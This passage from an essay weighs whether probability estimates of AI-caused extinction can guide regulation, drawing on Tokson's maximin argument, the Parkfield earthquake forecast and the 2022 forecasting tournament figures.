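The law professor Matthew Tokson gives a different reply in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments already act on risks they can't calculate precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. He recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin, which doesn't require an exact probability. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development could itself make catastrophe more likely. If extinction is the worst outcome both of restricting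 AI development and of not restricting it, maximin ranks the two policies equally.

Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the probability of each step towards extinction separately and multiply the results, since each step has some precedent. AI already beats people in narrow fields, existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goals, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. Splitting the forecast up makes it easier to criticise, but not necessarily more accurate. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of five, the product could be wrong by a factor of 125. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates of existential hazards. In one case, two teams used the same simple model of a pandemic caused by laboratory research and got answers that differed by a factor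 of more than ten million.

#### What the tests support

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown skill at forecasting takeover, and the sample sizes above suggest that nobody will. They are also right to demand reasons, as Parkfield shows. But the numbers can still be useful, because a judge can check whether they fall on schedule, move too much or contradict each other. A forecaster could pass all those checks and still be wrong about the danger.

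The lack of reliable probabilities doesn't favour leaving AI development alone either. One reader of their essay replied that the uncertainty also applies to restrictions, so they can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. Whether a government may restrict people on the basis of a disputed forecast is a moral question that scoring rules can't answer.

The quality of the estimate matters more for some policies than for others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that help however AI develops, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Similarly, the 1994 review of the Parkfield forecast recommended keeping the instruments there even though the forecast had failed, because a 10% annual chance of an earthquake was still high enough to justify the small extra cost. The instruments were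 running when the earthquake came, and *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) reports that they recorded parts of the process that nobody had seen before.

A policymaker can find out how much depends on the forecast by working out the lowest risk at which each policy would be worth adopting. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. If an incident-reporting law is worth adopting at any risk above 0.1%, all of those experts' estimates are high enough to justify it, and so is the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If a halt to large training runs is worth adopting only above 5%, some of the estimates are high enough and others aren't, and the policymaker can't tell from the forecasters' records which to believe.
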